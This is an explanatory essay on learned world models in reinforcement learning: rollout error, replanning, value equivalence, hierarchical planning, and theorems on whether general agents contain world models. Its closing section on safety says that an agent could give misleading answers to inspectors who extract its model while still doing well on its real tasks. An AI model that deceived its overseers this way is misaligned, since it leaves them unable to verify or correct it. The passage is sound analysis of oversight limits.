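The same pattern appeared when the model was exact but the planner could sample only some of the possible futures. In RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover decides which rocks to examine, episodes last hundreds of steps. A planner that simulated 5,000 futures before each move did best at an intermediate planning depth of fewer than 20 steps, and the best depth was greater with 20,000 or 100,000 simulations.

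A planner with a short horizon can't account for rewards beyond it. If a robot plans ten moves ahead and its charger is fifteen moves away, every direction scores the same.

### Short rollouts from real states

One remedy is to estimate the reward beyond the planning horizon. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) does this with model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO stores states that the agent has visited in the real environment and starts a rollout, a simulated run of the model, from each. The rollouts are only k steps long, but they start from all stages of the task, so the model never has to simulate the whole task. MBPO uses the rollouts to train a policy and a set of Q-values, which estimate the reward after the simulation stops.

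Longer rollouts let the agent learn more about how its current policy would behave, but they also add model error. Let d be the amount by which the policy has changed since it collected the real data, and ε the model's error under the current policy, both as total variation distances. With rewards of at most 1 and an effective horizon H = 1/(1−γ), Janner and colleagues' bound on the gap between simulated and real reward simplifies to

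2( dH²γᵏ + εHk )

Rolling the model out for one step instead of none lowers the bound by 2H(d − ε), so the model is worth using only if its error, ε, is smaller than the change in the policy, d. Under an earlier version of the bound, using the model never helped, because that version assumed that the error rises by up to twice the change in the policy. When Janner and colleagues measured the error, it rose more slowly, especially for models with more training data.

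They then tested MBPO on simulated robots in tasks of 1,000 steps. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but led to worse policies, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, the model-free method it builds on, did after 3 million.

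A fixed rollout length is crude because a model may be accurate for fifty steps from one state and for only two from another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes a method that estimates where the model is accurate enough and ends each rollout when it leaves that region.

MBPO can reach distant goals with short model rollouts because its Q-values estimate the reward that comes after each rollout ends. But those Q-values apply to only one reward function. If the robot gets a new goal, the agent has to learn new Q-values before short rollouts can guide it to anything distant, even if the model still correctly predicts how the robot's leg moves.

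### Replanning after each observation

Many robot controllers carry out only the first action of a plan, measure the result and plan again. This stops prediction errors from building up while the robot acts. In the earlier example of a falling pole, the simulation's error grew to 7.9° after 70 steps. If the controller measures the pole's angle every five steps, each new prediction starts from the true angle and the error stays at about 0.006° or less.

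A planner that replans constantly needs its model to be accurate for only a few steps. *HaM-World* (2026) tested different planning horizons on four simulated control tasks, using a planner that replans at every step. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps for every task. At 20 steps, results on three tasks were 9% to 86% worse than at the original setting of 6, and planning required three to nearly five times as much computation.

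However, replanning doesn't correct a bad choice of where to go. In the earlier example of two routes, a robot on the risky route can see exactly where it is at every step, but its model still underestimates the risk ahead, so it learns of the danger only by breaking down. The bets in the extraction theorem are an extreme case, because the agent's first command commits it to one side before it has observed anything.

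*V-JEPA 2* (2025) shows both the strength and the limit of replanning on a real robot arm. Its world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, was trained on less than 62 hours of robot video, on top of a vision system trained on over a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The model predicts a latent state, a compressed representation of the next camera image. The planner evaluates 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds of refinement, picks the one whose predicted result best matches an image of the goal, carries it out and replans from a new camera image. It plans only one action ahead, and each decision takes 16 seconds.

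In two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data, the arm reached a target position every time. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model-free system that imitates recorded behaviour, succeeded in 15% and 10%. But for these tasks the experimenters gave the planner two intermediate images, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. To pick up a cup, the arm often has to move away from its final position first, and a planner that looks one action ahead rates that move as a step in the wrong direction. In later tests, the same kind of planner never succeeded when given only the final image.

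### Modelling only what affects value

A model can also be wrong about many things without affecting the plan. Suppose a lift takes the robot to room A 80% of the time and room B 20% of the time, and both rooms are equally far from the charger. A model that gives each room a 50% chance predicts the destination badly, but it still correctly values taking the lift as a way to reach the charger.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if the Bellman equation's sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state is the same under both models for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model, so it can use whichever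 is easier to learn.

This matters most for a model too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting such a model in the usual way, by maximizing the likelihood of the observed transitions, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one of the same size exists. The usual method may use the model's limited capacity on details that don't affect planning.

MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known example. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) explains that MuZero's model learns to predict future rewards, values and actions over several simulated steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the model's transitions have no training target of their own. MuZero's internal state therefore doesn't have to look like a Go board, as long as it leads to the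 right predictions.

But if the robot's goal changes from reaching the charger to being in room A, the error about the lift becomes a 30-percentage-point error in its chance of success. More generally, Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models. If the policies cover all the actions, each independent value function adds one equation for every state and action. Once there are as many independent functions as states, only the true transition probabilities remain. On the five-position track, five functions are enough to determine all fifty probabilities.

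MuZero doesn't conflict with the extraction theorem because it plays one game for one reward, while the theorem's premise covers every goal up to some depth. MuZero can therefore use a model that is wrong about everything irrelevant to that reward. The more goals an agent has to handle, the fewer such errors its model can have. Letcher and colleagues found something similar when recovering a model from Q-values, where their general guarantee needed as many goals as states.

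*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that, even when the goal stays the same, MuZero's model generalises poorly to policies unlike those used in training, which limits how much planning can improve on the current policy. MuZero gets round this partly because its search favours actions to which the policy already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MuZero's training objective, as normally used, doesn't always lead to the correct model or values, and proposes corrections.

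### Predicting in longer steps

A planner that has to look far ahead can make fewer predictions by having each one cover more time. By the simulation lemma, if a model makes one prediction instead of sixteen, that prediction can have about sixteen times as much error for the same overall error bound. The planner can use these long-range predictions as sub-goals and fill in the details with a second model that predicts short steps.

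*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, a two-level planner from researchers at Meta and several universities. Its high-level model predicts the result of a macro-action, which is a compressed description of a sequence of movements. The high-level planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal and takes the first predicted state as a sub-goal. A low-level planner then finds individual movements that reach the sub-goal, and both levels replan as new observations arrive.

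On recordings of robot arms, the low-level model was more accurate than the high-level model up to one second ahead, but less accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. To predict two seconds ahead, the low-level model needed up to 16 successive predictions, while the high-level model needed one.

The table compares HWM with a flat planner, which has only the low-level model, and with three agents that learn policies without planning. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a given position. In the mazes, it must navigate layouts it hasn't seen before. Distances are in time steps for Push-T and grid cells for the mazes.

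| Method | Push-T, 25 steps | Push-T, 50 steps | Push-T, 75 steps | Maze, 5–8 cells | Maze, 9–12 cells | Maze, 13–16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical planner (HWM) | 89% | 78% | 61% | 100% | 95% | 83% |
| Flat planner | 84% | 55% | 17% | 100% | 84% | 44% |
| HIQL (model-free, with sub-goals) | 55% | 30% | 20% | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GCIQL (model-free) | 40% | 25% | 7.5% | 85% | 40% | 33% |
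| HILP (learns policies for many goals) | 25% | 13% | 0% | 48% | 20% | 10% |

The flat planner does much better than the model-free agents at short distances, but at the longest distance HIQL does slightly better in both tasks. So a world model's advantage disappears with distance unless the planner uses the model differently.

The flat planner's success on Push-T also falls faster than it would at a constant failure rate. It succeeds 84% of the time over 25 steps, so a constant rate would give 71% over 50 steps and 59% over 75, but it actually succeeds 55% and 17% of the time. For HWM, the same calculation gives 79% and 70%, much closer to the actual 78% and 61%. We would expect roughly this pattern if prediction errors compound within a long plan but not between short ones.

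Longer plans are harder to search for, as well as more prone to compounding errors. In one test, the high-level model took the full sequence of individual movements as input instead of a compressed macro-action. It still made few predictions, but its success rate in the mazes was only 52% at medium distance and 37% at the longest, worse than the flat planner's. Much of HWM's advantage therefore seems to come from having fewer choices to search through.

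On the real robot arm, HWM moved a cup to the right place in 70% of trials and a box in 60%, given only an image of the final position. The flat planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, scored 0% on both. We can't infer much about model error from this large practical gain, because the flat planner failed mainly by avoiding moves that took it further from the goal image. π0.5-DROID, which learned to turn images and instructions into actions from roughly 77 times as much robot data as HWM, scored 68% with the cup and 36% with the box. It received its goals in words rather than images, so its comparison with HWM isn't exact.

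Planning in longer steps loses detail. Many of HWM's failures were near misses or errors in judging depth, perhaps because its sub-goals were too coarse to guide a precise grip. HWM also uses the same latent representation for near and far planning. In *Beyond a single latent space*, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue against this because distances between states become similar in a high-dimensional space, which makes it harder to identify which of two distant states is closer to the goal. Their system, Dual-WM, uses separate representations and models for near and far planning.

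*Beyond the Next Step* (2026) tests a model that can predict different numbers of steps ahead in a single prediction. When the goal was 100 steps away in TwoRoom, a task where an agent must find its way through a door, the model succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 36% for LeWorldModel, which predicts one step at a time. In a task where a robot arm moves cubes, the improvement was smaller, from 42% to 50%. These figures make the new model look somewhat better than it is, because they use whichever of three planners did best in each test.

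### Learning bounds that ignore the horizon

These experiments make distant goals look much harder, but some results in learning theory seem to imply the opposite. Wang and colleagues had shown that the number of practice episodes needs to grow only with powers of the logarithm of the horizon. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, removed the horizon altogether. For an environment with S states and A actions, the total reward that their algorithm loses over K episodes grows at most as

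√(SAK) + S⁸A³

apart from logarithmic factors, none of which contain H. For large K, this matches the best possible rate for problems in which each episode is a single decision. The price is a long start-up period. On the five-position track, S⁸A³ is about 3 million, so even without the constants and logarithms it takes some 30 million episodes to guarantee an average loss below 0.1.

This is consistent with the extraction theorem because longer episodes also supply more data. The counting bets required about 230 practice presses per attempt, so 230 episodes as long as the goal provide enough data at any depth, even though the required accuracy rises with depth.

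Wang and colleagues' proof contains this stricter requirement too. It uses a grid of candidate environments whose probabilities are multiples of a small unit, which shrinks as the horizon grows. A finer grid has far more candidates, but the number of episodes needed to choose among their best policies grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Zhou and colleagues avoid even the logarithm by counting the value functions that the same transition estimates have to work for. With H steps, there are up to H of them, one for each number of steps remaining. But values can only rise as the agent has more steps left, so if one rounds them down to multiples of 0.1, an environment with five states has at most 51 different value functions, however long the horizon is. The full proof builds on this idea with a more careful kind of rounding. It also requires the transition probabilities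 to stay the same throughout an episode. If they could change at every step, difficulty would in general grow at least as √H.

The results also define success differently. Both learning results measure absolute loss, so an agent can ignore long unbroken runs of successes with almost no increase in loss. The extraction theorem's relative regret counts those runs too, and the number of full-length episodes needed to prepare for them grows with their length. An agent with a regret of 0.1 would need about 11,000 such episodes for runs of 100 attempts and 110,000 for runs of 1,000. The learning results also concern a single task, and in Zhou and colleagues' version the agent already knows the task's reward function.

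### What learned world models can do now

The longest task that an agent has completed after training inside a learned world model is probably finding a diamond in the game Minecraft. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play, without letting it practise in the game. Dreamer 4 uses the world model before it plays, to train a policy on simulated experience, and doesn't plan during play.

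In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, the agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Another agent, built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on large amounts of text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes and found no diamonds.

Dreamer 4 covers this distance with several of the methods above. Its world model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context. A learned value function estimates rewards beyond the end of each rollout, but its discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds. To reach goals further away, the agent follows a sequence of tasks that Hafner and colleagues wrote, such as gathering materials and making tools. They leave discovering such sub-goals automatically to future work. The experiment shows that a world model can support many short tasks in a row when people supply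 the long-range plan.

The Dreamer 4 test does not show that model-based agents reach further than model-free ones, because the other agents in it imitated recorded play and none used model-free reinforcement learning on the same data. An earlier model-free agent from OpenAI found diamonds and made diamond pickaxes after learning from 270,000 hours of web video and practising in the game for 194,000 hours. The stronger claim for Dreamer 4 is that it needs far less data and no practice in the real environment.

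Its simulation is also unusually stable. Human players tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, which took many hundreds of actions. They completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. That model tended to generate large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. Two design choices helped limit drift. The model predicts the finished image representation directly, because the usual method leaves small errors that build up from frame to frame. It also adds a little noise to its own past predictions, so that it relies less on their exact details. Items in the player's inventory still sometimes change for no reason.

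Other recent models drift sooner. *Nano World Models* (2026) describes a small model that generates video of a shooting game from four real frames. Over the next 46 frames, the scene's layout and the camera's movement stay right, but the weapon and the surface textures gradually change. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares three models on simulated robot tasks. Their predictions look similar at first, but after 100 steps those of a LeWorldModel-style model are badly corrupted in all three examples. A model that learned from its own earlier predictions does better, and the paper's method, which builds on this, does better still. The comparison is by eye and covers only a few recordings.

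In the same robot tasks, the agent gets a reward only when it completes the task, so a short rollout may end before the agent learns anything. The researchers suggest that longer rollouts can therefore help despite drift, as long as the errors remain tolerable.

Good-looking predictions also don't guarantee a useful model. In *Nano World Models*, two versions that used representations from well-regarded vision systems made predictions for the Push-T task that barely depended on the agent's actions. Both failed completely at planning, because a planner can't choose between actions if the model predicts the same future for all of them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that developers should aim for errors that stay bounded over the whole planning horizon and don't distort decisions, not just low error on the next step.

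*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom in which, of three trained versions, the one with the best one-step accuracy was the worst planner for distant goals. A more accurate model may make the planner more confident, so that it chooses the largest possible movements and overshoots. Its objective doesn't penalise overshooting until the end of the plan. But the three versions also differed in how many past frames they could see, so the experiment can't establish that accuracy caused the worse planning.

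## Does the theorem settle the dispute over model-based AI?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal model of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to this view. They conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, that the difficulty of learning how the world works limits what any agent can do, and that people could check capable agents' plans by extracting their world models. These conclusions go further than the theorem, which concerns only what an outsider can compute from a policy.

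### Information, representation and use

Saying that an agent has a world model can mean that its policy determines the transition probabilities, that something inside the agent represents them, or that the agent plans with this representation. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* uses the term in the last two senses, comparing a world model to a snow globe that an AI carries inside it and can consult before acting. Theorem 1 proves only that the policy determines the probabilities.

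Suppose the robot on the track has memorised 5,050 answers, one for each of the 50 transitions and each threshold from 0 to 100, along with a routine for getting from place to place. If the answers are all correct, the robot has no regret on these bets, and an outsider can recover every transition probability to within 0.01. But the robot stores no probabilities and never plans, so it has no answer for a bet with 99 attempts instead of 100.

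Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the same point with noughts and crosses. A program could predict every board position perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. By their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can turn its internal activity into a simplified description of the world. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could extract it from the raw input.

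This definition covers only the current state of the world and leaves out the effects of actions. A robot that keeps an accurate record of its position could therefore have a world model according to Li and colleagues but not according to Richens and colleagues. The robot with the memorised answers would pass Richens and colleagues' 2025 test but could fail Li and colleagues' test. Some of the dispute is about which of these properties should be called a world model.

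Richens and colleagues point out that a network's policy is a function of its internal activity, so the information must be somewhere in the network, though it could be spread over thousands of separate answers. A better argument for an internal representation is that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store an answer to each. An agent that did well on all of them would have to work out its answers from something much more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem, and it applies only to agents that are competent at far more goals than the extraction algorithm uses.

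In their section on limitations, Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. They titled the 2025 conference version *General agents need world models* and later replaced "need" with "contain". The new title is closer to what they proved, although even "contain" could suggest a distinct component inside the agent. Their abstract still concludes that the agent must have learned a model, but the theorem doesn't strictly show this, since a designer could have built the information in.

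Even when an agent has an explicit model, its success may not depend on the model's accuracy. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, on simulated tasks with a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a two-jointed arm. They gave each model a recorded series of actions and compared the internal states it predicted with those it inferred from what actually happened. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their predictions were poor after a few steps. In the cart task, all three systems' predictions from images diverged from the actual motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

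Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may make up for errors in their world models. LeWorldModel has no such networks and must plan with its predictions, which weren't accurate enough for it to do well. The test recordings came from random actions, so they probably include situations that a trained agent would avoid, and the models may be more accurate in the situations it does encounter. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 agents also had only one task each, so their success doesn't contradict the theorem. But it does show that an agent's architecture and high reward aren't enough to infer that its model is accurate.

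### Is there a model-free path?

Model-free training could produce an agent that meets the theorem's conditions. Suppose the worn robot, whose right command works 30% of the time, learns the counting bets by playing them. It tallies wins for each threshold and picks the side that wins more often, without estimating the command's reliability. With 100 attempts per bet, it needs about 1,100 plays in total, or 110,000 presses, to tell (to within two standard errors) which side is better on each of the two closest bets. An outsider could then extract the 30% figure from its choices.

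Richens and colleagues don't deny this. They propose extracting world models from "any sufficiently capable model-free agent", which assumes that such agents can exist. Their phrase "no model-free path" means that every path involves learning a world model, at least implicitly. They argue that the difficulty of modelling a complicated world remains whichever method one chooses, although people had hoped that model-free training would avoid it.

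This reply seems right for agents that meet the theorem's premise. Extraction turns the agent's policy into a model using a few queries per transition, so any data that is enough to train the agent is also enough to build the model. But avoiding the work of modelling was only one reason to prefer model-free agents. They also don't have to search through possible plans before each action, and they can't be misled by a long simulation that has drifted from reality.

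The theorem also doesn't favour explicit models, since it applies equally to agents with and without them. Richens and colleagues recommend model-based designs because these address the learning problem directly and have advantages in data efficiency, planning, interpretability and safety. Those advantages need separate evidence, which is fairly good in the robot's case. If the robot counted successful presses instead of won bets, it would need about 45,000 presses to judge the two closest bets as reliably, and it could use the same estimate for bets of any length and for other goals that involve the command.

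In general, the evidence is more mixed. Letcher and colleagues cite a model-free method, delayed Q-learning, that needs about as much data as model-based methods without representing the transition probabilities. They also cite families of environments in which a circuit that computes the transition probabilities can be exponentially smaller than one that computes the best Q-values. In such cases, an explicit model could store what the agent needs far more compactly. They add that their method for extracting models from Q-values is not a substitute for model-based learning.

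The theorem also leaves room for something like Brooks's view. His machines could look at the world before deciding what to do, whereas the robot must answer each bet with its first command. A robot that began with no idea of p could choose well if it could first press the button 10,000 times and count the successes. It would know p by the time it chose, but its designers would only have needed to give it a way to find out.

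Richens and colleagues recognise that their result concerns tasks that an agent must get right without practice, and suggest that this could help explain how animals came to have world models. If a wrong choice between two routes could be fatal, even simple navigation would demand the kind of competence that the theorem assumes. Some theories explain these abilities by the demands of social life or by uncertain food supplies, but those explanations would then be unnecessary.

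### Does the difficulty of learning the world limit agents?

Data that can train a general agent can also be used to build a world model, so training the agent must be at least as hard as learning the model. Richens and colleagues infer that where people can't feasibly learn a domain's dynamics, nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at deep goals there. The agent would have to keep learning as it acts, and it could learn only as fast as the world responds to its actions.

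This limit applies to guarantees, and an agent that can't meet them may still be useful. Regret compares the agent with a policy chosen with full knowledge of the probabilities. Suppose nobody can measure the worn command's reliability to better than one percentage point. The robot that believes the figure is 31% fails any strict standard for its worst bet, but it may do as well as anyone with the same evidence. Similarly, a company's forecasting system could beat all its competitors in a market that nobody can model accurately.

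### Are the test goals too convenient?

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object that the goals in the 2025 proof feel unnatural. Each counting bet isolates one transition probability, so being good at all of them is hard to distinguish from knowing all the probabilities. If "general" means being good at all these bets, it is less surprising that general agents contain world models.

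More ordinary goals can reveal much less. Suppose the robot with the original motor can get from any of the five positions to any other as quickly as possible on average. Some of these 20 trips give it a real choice. To get from the right-hand end to the centre, for example, it can press left twice or press right once, which carries it round. Right is faster unless the left command is more than twice as reliable. Every other trip with a choice also depends on whether one command is more than twice as reliable as the other. An outsider who watched the robot make all 20 trips as quickly as possible would learn only that neither command is more than twice as reliable as the other, which would be true if the reliabilities were 80% and 72%, or 8% and 7%.

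Richens and colleagues reply that the proof requires competence only at a small set of simple goals, about n for each transition. This makes the theorem logically stronger, because it assumes less. The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because those goals are exactly the bets that seem contrived. Requiring so few goals also weakens the argument for an internal representation, because the agent could memorise the answers.

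An outsider who wants the whole model also needs a large set instead of the small one. Letcher and colleagues, including Richens, regard this as a drawback and point out that the 2025 result doesn't cover the more realistic case of single-step goals.

A more promising reply is that other sets of goals would also work. Richens and colleagues expect that many would, and Cifuentes's choice between two long runs is one example. The work on Q-values uses ordinary rewards, but the outsider then needs to see the agent's values as well as its choices. The goals must still be varied. Letcher and colleagues prove that with four or more states, there are environments whose transition probabilities can't be recovered from the Q-values for any single reward function, even given the values for every policy and every discount factor.

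The argument therefore depends on whether ordinary training makes agents good at goals like these. The theorem describes something important about an agent that learns thousands of natural tasks and then handles the counting bets well without practising them, but its guarantee doesn't apply to an agent that fails them, however useful that agent may be.

### How much does a single policy reveal?

Harwood and colleagues replace the special goals with a single reward function that depends only on the state. It can be any function that doesn't give every state the same reward. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities and treats all possible environments as equally likely. If the observer then learns which policy is optimal, the information gained about the environment is exactly

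|S| log₂|A| bits

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. That is 5 bits for the robot's track and about 46 bits for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions.

The policies here depend only on the current state, so each assigns one action to every state. With five states and two actions, there are 2⁵ = 32 policies. Swapping the effects of the two actions in one state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and learning which policy is best rules out 31/32 of those environments.

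Five bits is too little to specify even one probability to within 0.01, which takes nearly six, and a complete description of a five-state, two-action environment contains 40 independent probabilities. The counting bets provide far more information because there are so many of them. With 100 attempts, a perfect agent's switching point has 101 possible positions, so it can supply up to 6.7 bits about a single transition. Each answer is a choice between two commands and supplies at most one bit, so the outsider has to ask several questions about every transition.

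The five bits also depend on what the observer already knows. Someone who knows that the right command moves the robot right would learn less from its policy. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form in which an agent holds the information. Their result is still a useful contrast to the 2025 theorem, since it shows that an agent can be perfect at one task while its policy carries only a tiny part of a world model.

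### The good regulator theorem

The idea that competence requires a model is much older than either result. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a proof of what they called the good regulator theorem, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator here is anything, such as a thermostat, that controls something else.

Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't support the slogan that every good regulator must be a model of its system. The proof shows, under several strong assumptions, that any regulator making its surroundings as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy as the model, because it assigns an action to each state. But a policy that assigns the same action to every state also qualifies, so a heater stuck at one setting would count as a model of the house if that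 setting kept the temperature steady.

Nayebi relates this weakness to goal length, noting that a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control but fails once the agent must coordinate several steps. Li and colleagues found the 1970 paper inspiring but doubt that its assumptions hold for real neural networks. The 2025 theorem is a clear improvement because it gives numerical predictions that researchers can test.

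The theorem also differs from representation theorems in decision theory, such as Savage's, which show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had certain beliefs and desires. Those beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues point out that some beliefs and desires may fit even an agent that acts at random, and such a fit wouldn't show that the agent knows anything.

### Causal models and changed environments

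In a related earlier result, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The model is exact if the agent is optimal. An explanatory post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, classes this result as a "selection theorem", a type of theorem meant to show that agents selected for some kind of performance must have a certain property.

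Levine explains the proof with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. For illustration, suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients with a hidden condition and 30% of those without it, while treatment B cures 60% of everyone. An experimenter gradually raises the share of patients with the condition. An optimal agent switches from B to A when the share reaches 50%, and this switching point gives an equation relating the cure rates. The 2025 proof uses the same trick, with the threshold k in place of the share of patients.

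The two theorems cover different kinds of generality. The agent in the 2024 theorem has one known objective and makes decisions that don't affect the variables it is scored on, but its environment keeps changing. The agent in the 2025 theorem pursues many goals over many steps in an environment that never changes.

Richens and colleagues show that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing goals in a fixed one. Suppose a machine has a pump and a warning light that always switch on and off in the same time step. A transition table can record that they change together, but not whether the pump controls the light or the light's circuit controls the pump. A robot needs this information only if the machine is modified. If an engineer cuts the wire to the light, for example, the pump keeps running if it controls the light, but stops if the light's circuit controls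 it. The model that an outsider extracts under the 2025 theorem may therefore be exactly right about the original machine and still give no guidance about a modified one.

### What must an agent remember?

In the 2024 theorem, the agent is told what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies an agent that has to find this out for itself, so the paper is about what the agent's memory contains.

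Suppose the robot may start with either the original motor or the worn one, and its goal is to visit an end of the track and return immediately to the centre. Right is the more reliable command with the original motor and left with the worn one, so the robot should choose its direction according to which motor it has. If it does nearly as well as possible with both motors, its memory must therefore differ between the two cases when it chooses.

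The paper's first theorem gives a minimum for this difference. For example, suppose that any nearly optimal agent reaches the decision point at least 80% of the time, that the wrong action there loses 0.2 in reward, and that discounting has reduced the weight of rewards to 0.9 by then. If the agent's total reward is always within 0.01 of the best possible, the distributions of its memory states in the two cases must have a total variation distance of at least 0.86, where 1 means no overlap.

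Unlike Theorem 1, this result is about the inside of the agent. But it requires only that the agent distinguish between the two motors, and a single bit recording which one is fitted would be enough. If going left were best with both motors, the agent wouldn't need even that bit.

The paper's second theorem goes further and recovers the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory. It assumes that this memory is sufficient to predict the values of special probe goals, where each value is an average over possible next states. An agent that can predict these averages more or less has the transition probabilities already, so the conclusion is close to the premise. Nayebi gets somewhat further by assuming instead that two agents have almost no regret and store nothing they don't need. Their memories must then encode the same distinctions, though possibly in different ways.

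### Could extracted models make agents safer?

Several proposals for AI safety depend on an accurate model of the agent's environment, which people would use to check plans before the agent acts. Richens and colleagues worry that capable model-free agents will arrive before anyone can build such models, and suggest extracting the models from the agents. The same algorithm would work for every agent without access to its internal workings, and the bound on the model's error would tighten as the agent became competent at deeper goals. Levine notes that safety practice now relies on reading models' written reasoning, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. A method that needs only the agent's choices would therefore be valuable.

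The number of queries is the most obvious obstacle. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible states. With ten actions, that makes about 10¹⁹ transition probabilities. At seven queries each and a million queries per second, extracting them all would take about 2.6 million years. Checking a single plan takes far fewer queries. If the plan can pass through 1,000 states, with one action and five possible outcomes in each, 35,000 queries are enough, but the inspector must already know which outcomes are possible.

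The inspector also needs a description of the states to write the goals. If the motor's reliability depends on its temperature and the description omits temperature, the right command no longer has a single success probability to extract. This is a serious problem for the most interesting use, learning from an agent that understands a domain better than people do, because such an agent may rely on concepts that its inspectors lack. Levine asks whose variables a recovered model should use, and whether people could always translate an AI system's concepts into their own. Some mathematical results give conditions under which translation is possible, but the general question is open.

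An extracted model may also omit the events that matter most for safety, because it can assign rare transitions a probability of zero. With 100 attempts per bet, it would omit a hazard that has a 0.1% chance of occurring on each press, even though that hazard has a 39% chance of occurring at least once in 500 presses. By the simulation lemma, a model whose next-state predictions are wrong by one percentage point could also misjudge the chance of an accident during a 100-step plan by as much as 63 percentage points.

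Inspectors would also have to trust the agent's answers. Since nobody plays the bets out, an agent could give misleading answers and still perform well on its real tasks, and an inspector who doesn't know the true probabilities couldn't tell. Cifuentes and Nayebi found that the guarantees are even weaker for agents that randomise or are competent only on average.

Finally, a model extracted from an agent contains the agent's mistakes about the world. A model extracted from the pizza drone would give the motorway as the delivery address, and a plan to land there would pass the check. The check is more useful when the agent's information is right but its plan is bad, either because it planned poorly or because it is pursuing something its operators don't want. The inspector can then use the agent's own knowledge to predict the harm.
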